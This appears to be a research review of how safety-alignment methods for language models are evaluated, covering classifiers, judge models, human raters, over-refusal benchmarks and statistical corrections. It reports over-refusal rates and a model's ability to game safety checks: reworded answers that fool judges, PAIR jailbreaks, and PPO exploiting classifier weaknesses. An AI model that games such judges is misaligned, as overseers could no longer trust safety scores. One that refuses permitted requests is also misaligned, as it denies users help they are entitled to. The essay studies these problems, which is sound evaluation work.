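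If methods differ in which harms their answers help with, their ranking can depend on which harms the classifier's list includes. Suppose 6% of method A's answers help with lies of this kind and 2% help with crimes, while method B's shares are 1% and 4%. The PKU list includes both harms, so A has 8% unsafe answers and B has 5%. Llama Guard 3's list includes only the crimes, so A has 2% and B has 4%, and the ranking reverses even if both classifiers are perfectly accurate.

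Older tools can differ even more. The OpenAI moderation tool that Ji and colleagues describe covered only hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it had no category for a guide to tax fraud.

Llama Guard's list of harm categories is part of its input, so a researcher can replace the list. Labelling the same answers under both the original list and PKU's 14 categories shows whether a reversal in the rankings comes from the definition of harm. The labels under PKU's list will probably be less accurate, because Llama Guard was trained on its own categories.

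Llama Guard's training data also overlaps slightly with BeaverTails. Inan and colleagues took their prompts from the opening questions in Anthropic's red-team conversations, and Ji and colleagues drew many of the BeaverTails prompts from the same source. The answers and labels differ, so Llama Guard is still much further from these methods' training than any Beaver model is.

### What four papers from 2026 used

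*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a classifier test that includes Safe RLHF. Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO) is a family of DPO-style losses that includes SafeDPO as a special case. It edits the preference pairs as SafeDPO does, then gives extra weight to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

The researchers started from two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and trained each one separately with BSO, SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They also trained a version of each with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary training on example answers. Each trained model gave one answer per test prompt. The unified Beaver reward model scored helpfulness, and an answer counted as safe if the unified cost model scored it zero or less. With this cut-off, the cost model is in effect a safety classifier that uses PKU's list.

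For the Llama models, Nguyen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4, a general language model, label every answer safe or unsafe. Its prompt listed 13 of PKU's 14 harms, leaving out controversial topics. These labels therefore come from a different model but use nearly the same definition of harm.

BSO came first on both helpfulness and safety under both evaluators. Under DeepSeek, SafeDPO was also fairly safe, while SACPO and Safe RLHF fell between SafeDPO and the SFT model. The results appear only in plots, so it is hard to say how large BSO's leads were. BSO's settings probably favour the Beaver models, so it is useful that BSO also came first under DeepSeek. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of the safety penalty C and six of another parameter on the Qwen model. They scored each with the Beaver models and seem not to have used DeepSeek to choose between them. At the best value of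 C, BSO was only slightly safer than SafeDPO.

A second paper with a Safe RLHF baseline reached a different result. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that doesn't change the model's weights. In its best version, the model writes several answers to a prompt and LARA picks the one with the highest r − λc, using a λ found beforehand on a small set of prompts. The researchers compared LARA with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SFT on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety under both the unified Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini, which rated each quality from 1 to 10.

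Safe RLHF ranks first in one paper and below BSO in the other, although both used the unified Beaver models and a Llama-3.2-3B model, so the evaluator is an unlikely cause. Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the Alpaca data, while Nguyen and colleagues started from Meta's instruction-tuned release, which already had safety training. Each paper also ran Safe RLHF separately, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. Re-scoring the answers with another classifier wouldn't remove either difference.

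A safety classifier would help interpret the LARA experiment. Across methods and values of λ, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of LARA also hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, and they recommend the Beaver models for judging the trade-off. That is plausible, but LARA's own reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails labels, so the Beaver models could be responding to λ partly because they share those models' errors. A classifier trained on other labels could test this. If the share of answers it labels safe rises with λ, GPT-4o-mini failed to detect a real improvement.

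The other two papers compare new methods with SafeDPO but not with Safe RLHF, so they can't show whether a DPO variant beats Safe RLHF. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B, an open general model, to decide whether answers were safe. They avoided commercial judges because those filter out some harmful material. If the worst answers go ungraded, a method that produces more of them may look safer.

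*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) reports attack success rates, the share of malicious prompts that got an unsafe answer. It doesn't name the model or rule that decided which answers were unsafe, so readers can't repeat the labelling or work out how much it had in common with the training data.

### When style changes the label

Classifiers learn from examples, so they can mislabel an answer in an unfamiliar style even when its content is familiar. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested widely used safety judges. On the same dataset, changing only the style of the answers raised a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful answers it labels safe) by up to 24 percentage points. Altering the answers' wording to fool the judges made some judges label every harmful answer safe.

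A 24-point difference in how often a classifier misses unsafe answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of method A's answers and 8% of method B's are unsafe, and the two methods write in different styles, so the classifier misses 34% of A's unsafe answers and 10% of B's. If it raises no false alarms, it flags 6.6% of A's answers and 7.2% of B's as unsafe.

The deliberate attacks matter less here because none of these methods trained against Llama Guard. They would matter if someone used a classifier as the safety signal in PPO, because PPO can lead a model to exploit the same weaknesses without anyone intending it.

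Tone can have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. The judges were general models rather than dedicated classifiers, but methods trained on different refusals will apologise at different rates.

Safety classifiers can also be less accurate on new kinds of prompt. Inan and colleagues measured the first Llama Guard by average precision, which is 1 when every harmful item gets a higher score than every harmless one. The classifier scored 0.945 on prompts from their own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Some of that drop comes from ToxicChat's different definition of harm and from its small share of harmful messages, which makes high precision harder to reach. The test also covered prompts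 rather than answers. Even so, published accuracy may not carry over to the output of a new training method.

The rewriting test for keyword sensitivity in cost models also works for safety classifiers. A researcher can rewrite a few hundred answers from each method as lists, with an added apology, or in a plainer tone, and count how often the classifier's label changes for each method.

Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks. Ji and colleagues had four models answer 140 red-team prompts, ten for each PKU category, and compared labels from their own classifier, GPT-4 and people. The three largely agreed, but they all used the same definition of harm, and different errors can cancel out to produce similar totals.

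High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly everything is safe. Two classifiers that each pass 97% of answers at random would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 96% gives a kappa of only about 0.31. A list of the answers on which the classifiers disagree, with a count for each method, is more informative.

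### Ties near 100%

Modern models often give safe answers to nearly every prompt in a standard test. If two methods score 99% and 98% on 500 prompts each, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take nearly 1,200 prompts per method.

Using more prompts doesn't remove the classifier's own errors, which are larger relative to the number of unsafe answers when nearly all answers are safe. Suppose 10 of a method's 1,000 answers are unsafe. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones will flag 9 of the 10, along with about 10 safe answers. More than half of the flags are then false, and one method's one-point lead may come entirely from the classifier wrongly flagging the other's refusals. A person can read every flagged answer when there are so few, but would also need to read a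 sample of the unflagged ones to look for unsafe answers that the classifier missed.

Harder prompts can separate the methods again, but they may also change the order. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2-7B, SafeDPO was safer than plain DPO on StrongREJECT, a set of direct harmful requests, by 86.5% to 84.0%. Under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request, DPO was safer by 76% to 68%. The PAIR test used only 50 prompts, so DPO's lead amounts to four answers. A paper should therefore report results for each set of prompts separately rather than pick one set or average them all.

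### Over-refusal tests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score from a safety classifier. A broken model can also score well, because nonsense is rarely harmful. In the data from Cherednichenko and Klypa, eight pretrained models without instruction training had an average attack success rate of about 30% on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. After ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was about 43%. The pretrained models probably had the lower rate because they answered badly, not because they had learned to be careful, since their helpfulness scores were also much lower.

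XSTest addresses the refusal problem by testing models on 250 harmless but alarming prompts and 200 harmful ones that resemble them. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the harmful prompts but fails all the harmless ones, while a model that always complies does the opposite. Reporting both scores shows whether a model trained with a given method can tell the two kinds of request apart.

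Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half. Their method, B-DPO, adjusts how strongly DPO trains on each answer in a pair, depending on how well the model already seems to have learned it. Qwen2-7B gave safe responses to 84.5% of those prompts after training with B-DPO and 80.5% after SafeDPO, a difference of eight answers. The starting model scored 82.5%. Refusing more often would raise these scores, so they can't show whether B-DPO makes the model better at distinguishing harmful requests or only more cautious.

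Cherednichenko and Klypa measured both sides. Suan, their method, is a DPO-style loss with an added penalty that keeps the probabilities of the training answers close to the reference model's. They compared it with DPO, SafeDPO and IPO, a version of DPO designed to overfit less. Averaged over the eight models, their results are:

| Training | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval (1 to 5) |
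|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.6% | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 5.6% | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 22.6% | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.2% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

SafeDPO and DPO have the lowest attack success rates, but both refuse many harmless requests, and SafeDPO loses more than a point of helpfulness. Suan refuses far fewer harmless requests than either but gives more unsafe answers, so the table shows a trade-off rather than the superior safety alignment that Cherednichenko and Klypa claim. Suan is clearly safer than IPO and over-refuses at about the same rate.

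Some of SafeDPO's low attack success may come from damaged models. The Gemma-2 model trained with SafeDPO scored 2.1 for helpfulness on AlpacaEval, below the pretrained model's 2.8. Cherednichenko and Klypa mark some safety scores as irrelevant because the answers had become so poor. They took SafeDPO's settings from its paper, and these may not suit their setup, which used a compressed version of each model. They also chose one of Suan's settings partly by its results on XSTest. The difference in over-refusal is more convincing because it also appears on OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, which had no reported role in that choice.

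BSO needs such a test too. Nguyen and colleagues mention over-refusal as a possible side effect, but they evaluated BSO on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, which are mostly risky. Their formula gives a pair a training weight of

$$W = \frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

The λ in this formula is a tuning parameter, not the Lagrange multiplier. Before training, R is 1 for a pair with matching safety labels and $e^C$ for a safe answer paired with an unsafe one. With C = 30 and λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.5 and about 10¹⁵, respectively. Gradient clipping keeps the updates to a normal size, but if the code follows the formula, a safe-unsafe pair will dominate any batch that contains one. The safe answer in such a pair is often a refusal, so the model could easily learn to refuse too much.

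A safety classifier can't detect needless refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts, because it counts a refusal as safe. People or a judge model have to sort those answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Searching for words like "sorry" takes less work but misses answers that politely avoid the question.

The tests have limits too. With an over-refusal rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.9 points for 250 prompts, or 3 points for the 100 safe prompts that Cherednichenko and Klypa selected. The line between harmless and harmful is also debatable. One OR-Bench prompt asks how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, and some people would accept a cautious answer.

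The missing comparison with Safe RLHF would be a small job. Beaver-v1, Beaver-v3, SACPO and P-SACPO could each answer 1,000 red-team prompts and all 450 XSTest prompts, for 5,800 answers in total. Llama Guard would label the answers to harmful prompts twice, once with its own harm categories and once with PKU's, for 9,600 classifications. A judge or a few people would sort the 1,000 answers to safe prompts by how fully they comply.

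## Checking scores against human raters

When two automatic evaluators disagree, their scores alone can't show which one is wrong. Human ratings can help, because reward models, cost models, judges and classifiers all stand in for human judgment. But people rate answers under written instructions, and changing how those instructions define helpfulness can change which method wins. Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect, so it often makes sense to gather a small sample and use it to correct an automatic evaluator.

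### What the instructions decide

Ji and colleagues told the BeaverTails raters to ignore law and morality when judging helpfulness, so a more detailed and workable plan for a crime counted as more helpful. Under the harmlessness instructions, an answer with guidance, facts and legal background ranked above a bare refusal, although both are safe. Human harmlessness rankings can therefore partly reflect helpfulness, as GPT-4's harmlessness scores do.

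The same research group later produced labels that seem to follow a different rule. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sibling dataset of BeaverTails with 19 categories of harm instead of 14. In one of its examples, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer gives a plan, while the other refuses and suggests a lawyer, and the raters marked the refusal as more helpful. Under the BeaverTails instructions, the plan would presumably have been rated more helpful. The label doesn't fit the new instructions well either, since they treat safety as separate from accuracy, information and instruction-following. Perhaps the raters thought the plan was simply bad, because it would leave evidence by having the official sign a non-disclosure agreement.

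Raters need an explicit rule for scoring refusals. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that also handle images, rates helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety. A simple refusal scores 0, and a refusal with a useful next step scores 1. Suppose method C fully complies with 10% of harmful prompts, scoring 3 each time, and simply refuses the rest, for an average of 0.3. Method D refuses every prompt but always offers a useful next step, for an average of 1. If the instructions gave every refusal 0, D's average would fall to 0 and C would lead. Even if raters applied either rule perfectly, their ratings wouldn't show which rule was better.

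Training also brings raters closer to the researchers' standards. Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of BeaverTails labels in the first two weeks. Over two months, the raters' agreement with the research team rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some of that improvement came from fewer mistakes, but some must have come from learning the team's definition of harm. They also acknowledge that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, so a different group might rank the same answers differently.

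### The human evaluation of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models. They recruited the workers through a data annotation firm, which kept 70 of about 200 candidates after a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The evaluation set consisted of prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. For each prompt, raters saw answers from two models and chose which was more helpful and which was more harmless.

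Dai and colleagues report that both Elo scores improved significantly over the three rounds. They give exact gains only for Beaver-v3 and plot the results for Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. The win rates below follow from the Elo formula.

| Beaver-v3 against Alpaca-7B | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Elo gain | 364 | 245 |
| Helpfulness, expected win rate | 89% | 80% |
| Harmlessness, Elo gain | 238 | 268 |
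| Harmlessness, expected win rate | 80% | 82% |

Crowdworkers also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The harmful share fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 results "almost consistent". That is fair for harmlessness, but on helpfulness the two results differ by 119 Elo points. Beaver-v3 would lose one helpfulness comparison in five under GPT-4 and only one in nine under human raters. This difference can't reverse the order of Beaver-v3 and the model it was compared with, because they are so far apart, but it could easily reverse the order of two good alignment methods with closer scores.

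Beaver-v3's 89% win rate for helpfulness among human raters is also surprisingly high. If raters labelled and compared answers to the same prompts, then Alpaca-7B gave an unsafe answer and Beaver-v3 a safe one on at least half of them. Even if Beaver-v3 won on all the other prompts, it would need to win on nearly 80% of the prompts where only its answer was safe to reach 89%. That is hard to reconcile with instructions to rank a workable crime plan above a refusal. Either many of Alpaca-7B's unsafe answers were also unhelpful, or the raters gave credit for informative refusals.

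The Beaver cost models broadly agree with human raters. The unified cost model scores about half of Alpaca-7B's answers as unsafe, close to the 53.08% that raters judged harmful, and scores most of Beaver-v3's as safe. Ji, Hong and colleagues later tested a newer cost model against human safety grades, where a grade of 3 or lower meant unsafe. The model's zero point fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the raters' cutoff. But the raters in both studies followed guidelines from the group that built the models, so the agreement doesn't show how the cost models would compare with people who define harm differently.

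Dai and colleagues used human raters only for Alpaca-7B and the Beaver rounds, so their human evaluation doesn't show that Safe RLHF beats other training methods. They used GPT-4 to compare Safe RLHF with ordinary PPO and with fixed weights on reward and cost. The human evaluation included no constrained DPO variant, but Kim and colleagues later ran a human study that included both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF.

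The human raters also seem to have come from the team that labelled the training data, so the reward and cost models had learned this team's preferences. Dai and colleagues chose checkpoints using the unified scoring models and human ratings on a small test set. They did the same for their own baselines, which keeps those comparisons fair. But a constrained DPO variant chosen without such ratings would be at a disadvantage if the same raters compared it with a Beaver model.

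### How often people agree

The two PKU papers from 2023 and 2024 report how often crowdworkers gave the same verdict. Cohen's kappa makes the figures easier to compare. The kappa values below for the comparisons assume that chance agreement is 50%.

| What crowdworkers judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, BeaverTails | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| More helpful answer, BeaverTails | 62.39% | 0.25 |
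| More harmless answer, BeaverTails | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| More helpful answer, Safe RLHF | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safer answer, Safe RLHF | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Better answer overall, Safe RLHF | 61.65% | 0.23 |

People agree much more often about whether an answer is unsafe than about which of two answers is better. Safe-or-unsafe labels are therefore more reliable than harmlessness rankings for checking an evaluator, and claims about helpfulness need more ratings.

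Ji, Hong and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 82.3% of the time and with researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than crowdworkers agreed with researchers (83.8%). These figures may not reflect independent judgments, because the crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before deciding, and GPT-4 then checked a fifth of the finished labels. If people independently agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of answers and gave in to its suggestion in a third of the other cases, the measured agreement would be 83%.

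These figures don't carry over to newer judges, and recent work gives reasons to measure again. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a system that judges safety under any written policy it is given. Some PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped when the system applied a policy based on the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Most of the flips were borderline answers that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. Not every such flip is the judge's mistake, because the judge and the raters followed different rules. A fair test would give both the same definition of safety.

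Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Ji and colleagues compared human labels with those of GPT-4 and their own classifier, the evaluators disagreed more about the two Alpaca models than about the two safer chat models. A judge can therefore match people well on one method's answers and less well on another's, which an overall agreement figure wouldn't show. Helpfulness needs a separate figure because raters agree much less about it than about safety.

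### A rating protocol

A human check of two methods could work as follows.

1. Before anyone rates an answer, the researcher writes down what counts as unsafe and what counts as helpful. The instructions say how to score a bare refusal, a refusal with advice and a partial answer.
2. The researcher samples 200 prompts of each of three types: everyday requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and harmful requests. Both methods answer all 600, and the results stay separate by type.
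3. Raters don't see the name of the method or any automatic score, and the order of answers is random. Some methods have recognisable phrases, such as a standard opening for refusals, so the raters shouldn't know which methods are being compared.
4. One group labels each answer safe or unsafe on its own. Another group sees the answers in pairs and chooses the more helpful one, without seeing the safety labels.
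5. Two people make each judgment and a third settles disagreements. The paper reports raw agreement and kappa for each method and prompt type.

This comes to 2,400 safety labels and 1,200 helpfulness comparisons, plus the tie-breaks. Ji and colleagues also split the task, after first having raters judge safety and rank answers in one step. In the two-stage version, raters checked each of the 14 harms separately, and agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%. These raters saw the safety labels while ranking helpfulness, which makes sense for keeping training data consistent but could bias a test of methods.

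Having several people rate each answer matters most when unsafe answers are rare. The BeaverTails agreement figure implies that a rater mislabels about 10% of answers. If those errors are random and 5% of a method's answers are unsafe, one rater will label 14% unsafe. Taking the majority label of three independent raters lowers this to 7.5%, and using five lowers it to 5.8%. Raters must make fewer errors than this on clear refusals, since they flagged only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers, but researchers still shouldn't treat one person's labels as the truth.

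### Correcting an evaluator's unsafe rate

An evaluator can make two kinds of error about safety. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it flags. Together they determine what it reports:

$$\text{observed unsafe rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

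Ji, Hong and colleagues measured both errors for several classifiers against their own human labels. The last column shows the formula's result for a method that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Observed rate if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

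These errors can change the order of two methods only if they affect the methods differently. Suppose method A refuses in alarming language, while method B sometimes gives harmful advice in a calm, professional tone. The evaluator would flag many of A's safe answers and miss many of B's unsafe ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 5% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
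| False-alarm rate | 6% | 1% |
| Observed unsafe rate | 10.2% | 6.5% |

The evaluator's harm rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.2% for A and 0.08 × 0.7 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 6.5% for B. A therefore appears more harmful than B, even though it is safer.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

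With each method's own error rates, this correction recovers 5% for A and 8% for B. With the two methods' average error rates (a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%), it gives 8.8% for A and 3.9% for B, which is still the wrong order. Different averages wouldn't help, because a correction that uses the same error rates for both methods keeps the observed order as long as sensitivity exceeds the false-alarm rate. Researchers therefore have to estimate the error rates separately for each method.

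People can estimate sensitivity more efficiently by checking flagged and unflagged answers separately than by checking one random sample, because 200 random answers from A would include only about ten unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 answers from each method, the evaluator flags about 102 of A's and 65 of B's. People find that 45 of A's flagged answers and 56 of B's are unsafe. They also check 300 random unflagged answers from each method, where they should find about two unsafe answers for A and eight for B. Scaling those up to all the unflagged answers adds roughly 5 unsafe answers for A and 24 for B, for totals of about 50 and 80.

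This takes 767 checks instead of 2,000. The three-point difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points for these answers, or 1.3 points if the prompts are treated as a sample from a larger population.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a general statistical method for combining many automatic scores with a few human ones. Let f be the evaluator's verdict on an answer, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let h be the human verdict. The evaluator alone scores N answers, and people and the evaluator both score another n, chosen at random. The estimate of the unsafe rate is

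$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the evaluator's average, and the second is its average error on the answers that people checked. For method A, the evaluator's rate is 10.2% and people typically find a rate 5.2 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 5%. For B, people find a rate about 1.5 points higher, so the corrected estimate is 8%. The estimate is right on average, however bad the evaluator is, as long as the human sample is random and the correction uses each method's own answers. If people checked flagged answers more often than others, those answers need less weight.

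The same formula works for other measures. For a cost model, f can be a yes-or-no label with the cutoff at zero. For a GPT-4 judge, f can be 1 when the judge picks method A and 0 when it picks method B, and h can record human raters' choices in the same way.

A bad evaluator can make the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it. When N is large, the variance of the estimate is about Var(h − f)/n, compared with Var(h)/n for human ratings alone. For method B, Var(h − f) is 0.033 and Var(h) is 0.074, so the evaluator more than halves the variance. For method A, the values are 0.059 and 0.048, so adding the evaluator makes the estimate slightly less precise than human ratings alone. The evaluator disagrees with people on 6.2% of A's answers, which is more than the share of A's answers that are unsafe.

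A common remedy is to multiply f by a weight ω in both sums. When N is large, the best ω is the covariance of h and f divided by the variance of f. For method A, this gives ω = 0.44 and reduces the variance to 0.030, the same reduction as having people rate about 1.6 times as many answers.

The judge's scores improve helpfulness estimates less. In a close contest between two methods, Var(h) is about 0.25 and Var(h − f) is roughly the share of prompts on which the judge and the rater disagree. Without the weight, the judge therefore improves precision only if it agrees with the rater on more than 75% of prompts. Few judges are likely to reach 75%, since the PKU raters agreed with each other on only 62% to 69% of helpfulness comparisons. With 70% agreement and the best weight, adding the judge's scores improves precision as much as collecting about 19% more human ratings.

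## Deciding whether the order of methods has changed

When a second evaluator ranks two methods differently, the cause may be the evaluator, a new set of answers, different method settings, or chance. To identify the cause, researchers need to change one of the first three at a time and measure how much variation chance alone produces.

### Fixed answers, then new prompts

Each method answers the same prompts under the same sampling settings. Every evaluator then scores all the stored answers, so any change in the order of methods comes from the evaluators. In a second step, a single evaluator scores the methods' answers to other sets of prompts.

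A judge's written instructions count as part of the evaluator. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) stored six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify them under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording.

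The second step matters because new prompts can also change the order. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and with DPO, both without a cost constraint. It then used a single judge, Llama-3.1-70B, to measure how often each model gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused.

| Test prompts | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
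| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| BeaverTails | 12.6% | 18.0% |
| DataAdvisor | 2.6% | 0.4% |

At a sampling temperature of 0.1 and under the same judge, DPO is safer on the first two sets and PPO is safer on the third. At temperature 1, the DataAdvisor rates were 2.4% and 2.0%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 1,000 prompts. Sampling settings therefore have to stay fixed as well.

Papers usually differ in both their evaluators and their prompts. Suppose method A leads B by four points in one paper and trails by two in another. The six-point change could come from the evaluator, the prompts or both, and finding out which requires testing each paper's prompts with the other paper's evaluator. The SACPO and PD-DPO papers disagree in this way, and they also used different Beaver models. If the answers from one paper are published, anyone can score them with the other paper's evaluator,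 which provides one of the two missing combinations without generating new answers.

Zhang's second experiment shows that comparing judge models can be misleading when their prompts also differ. It divided the 12 prompts among three judge models and gave GLM-5 the four strictest wordings. On those wordings, GLM-5 was more lenient than Sonnet. It classified 14.2% of answers as harmful, while Sonnet's published rates for the same wordings in the first experiment average 17.0%. GLM-5 looks stricter within the second experiment because Sonnet, using less strict wordings, classified only 7.9% of answers as harmful.

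### Helpfulness at equal safety

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and safety and better on at least one. We can then rank them without deciding how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth.

Often neither method dominates, as with C-DPO and Beaver-v1, which had different average costs. The researcher then runs each method at several values of λ or the cost limit, plots helpfulness against safety, and compares the methods' helpfulness at equal safety. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) includes such curves for BeaverTails, drawn from five weightings of helpfulness against harmlessness. Comparing two methods at the same weighting isn't enough, because the same weight can make one method much more cautious than the other.

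Wachi and colleagues published win rates that allow a comparison of helpfulness at similar levels of safety. At β/λ = 0.05, SACPO's safety win rate is within a point of Beaver-v1's, and its helpfulness win rate is 12.6 points higher. For P-SACPO, linear interpolation between the results at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75 suggests that, at the same safety win rate as Beaver-v1, its helpfulness win rate would be about 78%, or 18 points higher than Beaver-v1's.

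With only 83 safety prompts, the safety match is uncertain by several points. This matters little here because SACPO's helpfulness changes slowly along the curve. Even at β/λ = 0.025, where SACPO scored well above Beaver-v1 on safety, it led on helpfulness. But the comparison includes only one Safe RLHF result, and the order could differ at another level of safety. Showing that one method is better across safety levels would require Safe RLHF runs at several cost limits.

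Researchers also have to find the point of equal safety again for each safety evaluator. In this invented example, a single reward model measures helpfulness, and two evaluators measure the share of safe answers.

| Run | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, λ = 1 | 70 | 90% | 82% |
| Method A, λ = 2 | 64 | 94% | 88% |
| Method A, λ = 4 | 57 | 97% | 92% |
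| Method B | 60 | 90% | 92% |

Under the cost model, A matches B's safety at λ = 1 and is 10 points more helpful. Under the classifier, A matches B's safety only at λ = 4, where it is 3 points less helpful. Someone who used the classifier to score only A's λ = 1 run would find A more helpful but less safe than B, and would miss that B is more helpful at equal safety. The stored answers should therefore cover every setting of every method, not only the setting that looked best under the first evaluator.

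### What survives a change of scale

Two reward models can rank answers the same way and still spread their scores differently. If the second model's scores are the first's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, the methods' average scores stay in the same order. One method's lead over another, divided by the spread of scores, also stays the same.

Other changes of scale keep the rank of every answer but can reverse the order of the methods' average scores. Suppose two methods answer the same three prompts, and a second reward model gives each answer the square root of the score it got from the first.

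| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, first scale | 1 | 1 | 16 | 6.00 |
| Method B, first scale | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5.67 |
| Method A, square roots | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Method B, square roots | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |

All six answers keep their ranks, but A has the higher average on the first scale and B on the second, because A's one big win counts for less on the second. A judge's scale that stops at 10 can have a similar effect, since it limits how far an exceptional answer can score above the others.

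B scores higher on two of the three prompts on both scales, so the number of prompts each method wins doesn't change as long as the new scale keeps the scores in the same order. The share of answers above a cost threshold also stays the same if the threshold is converted to the new scale. But win counts don't show the size of each win, so a method that is slightly better on most prompts and terrible on a few will look good. It makes sense to report both the win count and the average, and to check whether a few extreme answers explain any disagreement between them.

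Win rates against a fixed third model are less robust than head-to-head win rates. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings based on one fixed opponent with rankings based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the choice of opponent changed the agreement between the two kinds of ranking by 0.14 on Kendall's tau, a measure explained below. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set, probably because nearly every model loses to it, which leaves their win rates close together.

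### Prompts and training seeds

A paired bootstrap estimates how much a lead depends on which prompts were in the test. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts method B's score from method A's, then draws a new sample of the same size from these differences, with replacement, and averages it. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval for the lead.

Pairing the two methods' answers to each prompt matters because some prompts are harder for every method. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the variance of the difference is 36 + 36 − 36 = 36. Ignoring the pairing would give 72, which increases the uncertainty as much as halving the number of prompts.

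The same procedure can test whether the size of A's lead differs between two evaluators. In every resample, it divides A's lead under each evaluator by that evaluator's spread of scores, then subtracts one result from the other. If the interval for this difference excludes zero, the lead differs between the evaluators by more than the choice of prompts can explain.

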